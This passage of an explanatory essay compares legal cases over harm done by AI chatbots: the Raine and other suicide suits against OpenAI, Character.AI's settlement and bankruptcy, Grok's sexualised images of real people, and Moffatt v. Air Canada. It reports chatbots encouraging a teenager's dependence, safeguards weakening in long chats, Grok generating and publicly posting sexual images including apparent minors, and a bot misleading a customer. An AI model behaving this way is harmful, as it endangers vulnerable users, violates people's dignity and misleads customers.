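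The terms may not help OpenAI much either. California generally lets minors cancel their contracts, and if a minor dies, the heirs can cancel them. The argument about earlier risk is stronger, because the Raines have to show that ChatGPT contributed to their son's death, and a jury could reasonably find that hard to decide.

Seven more suits against OpenAI over similar harms followed in California in November 2025, several of them over suicides. Florida's suit of June 2026 has ten counts, including two for negligence and two for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The Florida Attorney General seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". Suing an individual is one way to avoid the problem of many hands, but the state will have to show what Altman himself knew and did, rather than what the company did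 under him.

### Character.AI and an empty purse

Character.AI let users talk to invented characters, including companions and lovers. Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, became deeply attached to one of them and died by suicide in February 2024. The app already displayed a reminder that everything the characters wrote was made up, but such a warning does little for a child who is emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

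Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in a Florida federal court that October. Google had hired the founders back and paid to license the company's technology. Character.AI expressed sorrow and announced new protections for minors, but argued in court that the First Amendment protected what its chatbot wrote. In May 2025 the judge declined to treat the output as protected speech at that stage and let most of the case continue, including claims against Google.

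Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states. No jury decided who was at fault, and the terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell who paid what.

Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue for damages, a right that SB 53 does not give victims.

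Character.AI's bankruptcy may be a bigger problem for families with later claims than any argument about responsibility. The company, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced on 12 October 2026 that it was bankrupt, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December it announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

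Bankruptcy normally pauses private suits against the company and puts people with injury claims in line with other creditors, behind lenders who hold security. Suppose $20 million is left after the lenders and lawyers are paid, and valid claims total $200 million. A person who would have won $5 million from a jury would get $500,000. A buyer can also often acquire a bankrupt company's assets without taking on its old debts, so the service may continue while the company that owes money for past harm has none left to pay.

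Whether these families can also sue Google matters more to them than how Character.AI described its duties. Joint and several liability would help them greatly, but only if Google were at fault.

Character.AI no longer had the money to compensate everyone, but state officials still had some power over what it did with its property. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes their objection to the company selling its record of what people had confided to its characters. Character.AI later announced that the buyer would receive users' data, but not the accounts or data of under-18s.

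### Grok's images

In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less. By then, X and xAI, which makes Grok, were parts of the same company. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

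xAI's usage policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. It had also sold a "spicy" setting for suggestive images and videos since the previous summer. Users could reasonably be unsure how seriously the company took the ban.

At first xAI emphasised the users' responsibility. Elon Musk wrote in early January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Punishing those users is right, since a man who asks for a sexual image of a colleague knows what he is doing. But the comparison with uploading leaves out that xAI's model made the images and often posted them in public from Grok's own account.

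On 9 January the company limited the image tool on X to paying subscribers, which a British government spokesperson called insulting to victims. Five days later X announced measures to stop all users from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. If the company could remove this ability in two weeks, it had a choice about offering it.

Regulators mostly acted against the company. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Bonta began investigating xAI that week and ordered it to stop, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X later in the month. In February, French police searched X's Paris offices as part of a wider criminal investigation.

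Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York over sexualised images that Grok had made of her. xAI responded by suing her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any claim there. She had accepted terms as a user, but other people had asked Grok for the images.

In this case, unusually, one business developed the model, operated the chatbot and owned the network. Apart from itself, it had no supplier or client to blame, only users.

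### The airline's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline did not give the reduction after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada refused a refund and offered him a C$200 coupon.

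Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal thought this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a legal person, though Air Canada never said so explicitly, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

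Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. This reasoning is relevant to every company that tells users to check its chatbot's answers, though a general warning beside each answer might give a company a better argument than the link gave Air Canada.

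In February 2024 the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. The tribunal didn't need to know who had built the chatbot or why it went wrong. Moffatt had dealt with the airline, and the airline could pursue its supplier. The decision binds no other court, but it shows how simple a case can be when the customer's loss is clear and the tribunal is cheap to use.

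### What five cases can show

The table sets the five cases side by side.

| Case | Company's position afterwards | Who had to answer | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | It should never have happened, and it concerns the whole industry | OpenAI, to several states and Congress | New rules on stopping tests; California's suit, filed in November 2026, is pending |
| *Raine v. OpenAI*, 2025 | Safeguards weaken in long chats; in court, the user misused the product | OpenAI and Altman | Parental controls; OpenAI denied liability in November 2025 |
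| Character.AI suits, from 2024 | Sorrow and new protections; in court, free speech | The company, its founders and Google | Several families settled in January 2026; bankruptcy in October |
| Grok images, from December 2025 | Users who make illegal images will face consequences | xAI and X | Tool restricted; investigations opened in January 2026 |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 | The airline isn't liable for what its chatbot tells people | Air Canada | C$812.02 awarded |

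Officials or victims pursued a company in every case in the table, whether the company had pointed to the industry, the user or the chatbot. But these cases became famous partly because somebody complained loudly or sued, so the table would not include a customer who lost C$650 because of a chatbot and gave up.

The cases are also a poor test of the critics' main worry, because in each one a single business ran the system that did the harm, under its own name or on its own computers. None involved a retailer and a developer who blamed each other. The Air Canada case came closest, but the tribunal looked only at the company that had dealt with the customer.

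The table also cannot show how much the wording mattered. That would require comparing similar failures at companies that described their responsibility differently, but these five cases differ in almost everything else too, including the size of the harm, the country and the money available. Only Moffatt's case, a dispute over an airline ticket, ended with a public finding of who was at fault.
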